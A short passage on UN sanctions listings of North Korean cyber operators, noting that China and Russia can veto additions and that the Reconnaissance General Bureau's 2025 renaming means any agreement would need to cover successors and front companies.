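China and Russia can block additions to the list, as they did in 2022 when they vetoed a draft that named Lazarus. North Korea renamed the Reconnaissance General Bureau in 2025, so the agreement would have to cover successors and front companies. Otherwise, Chinese police could say that the operators in Shenyang worked for an organisation not on the list.
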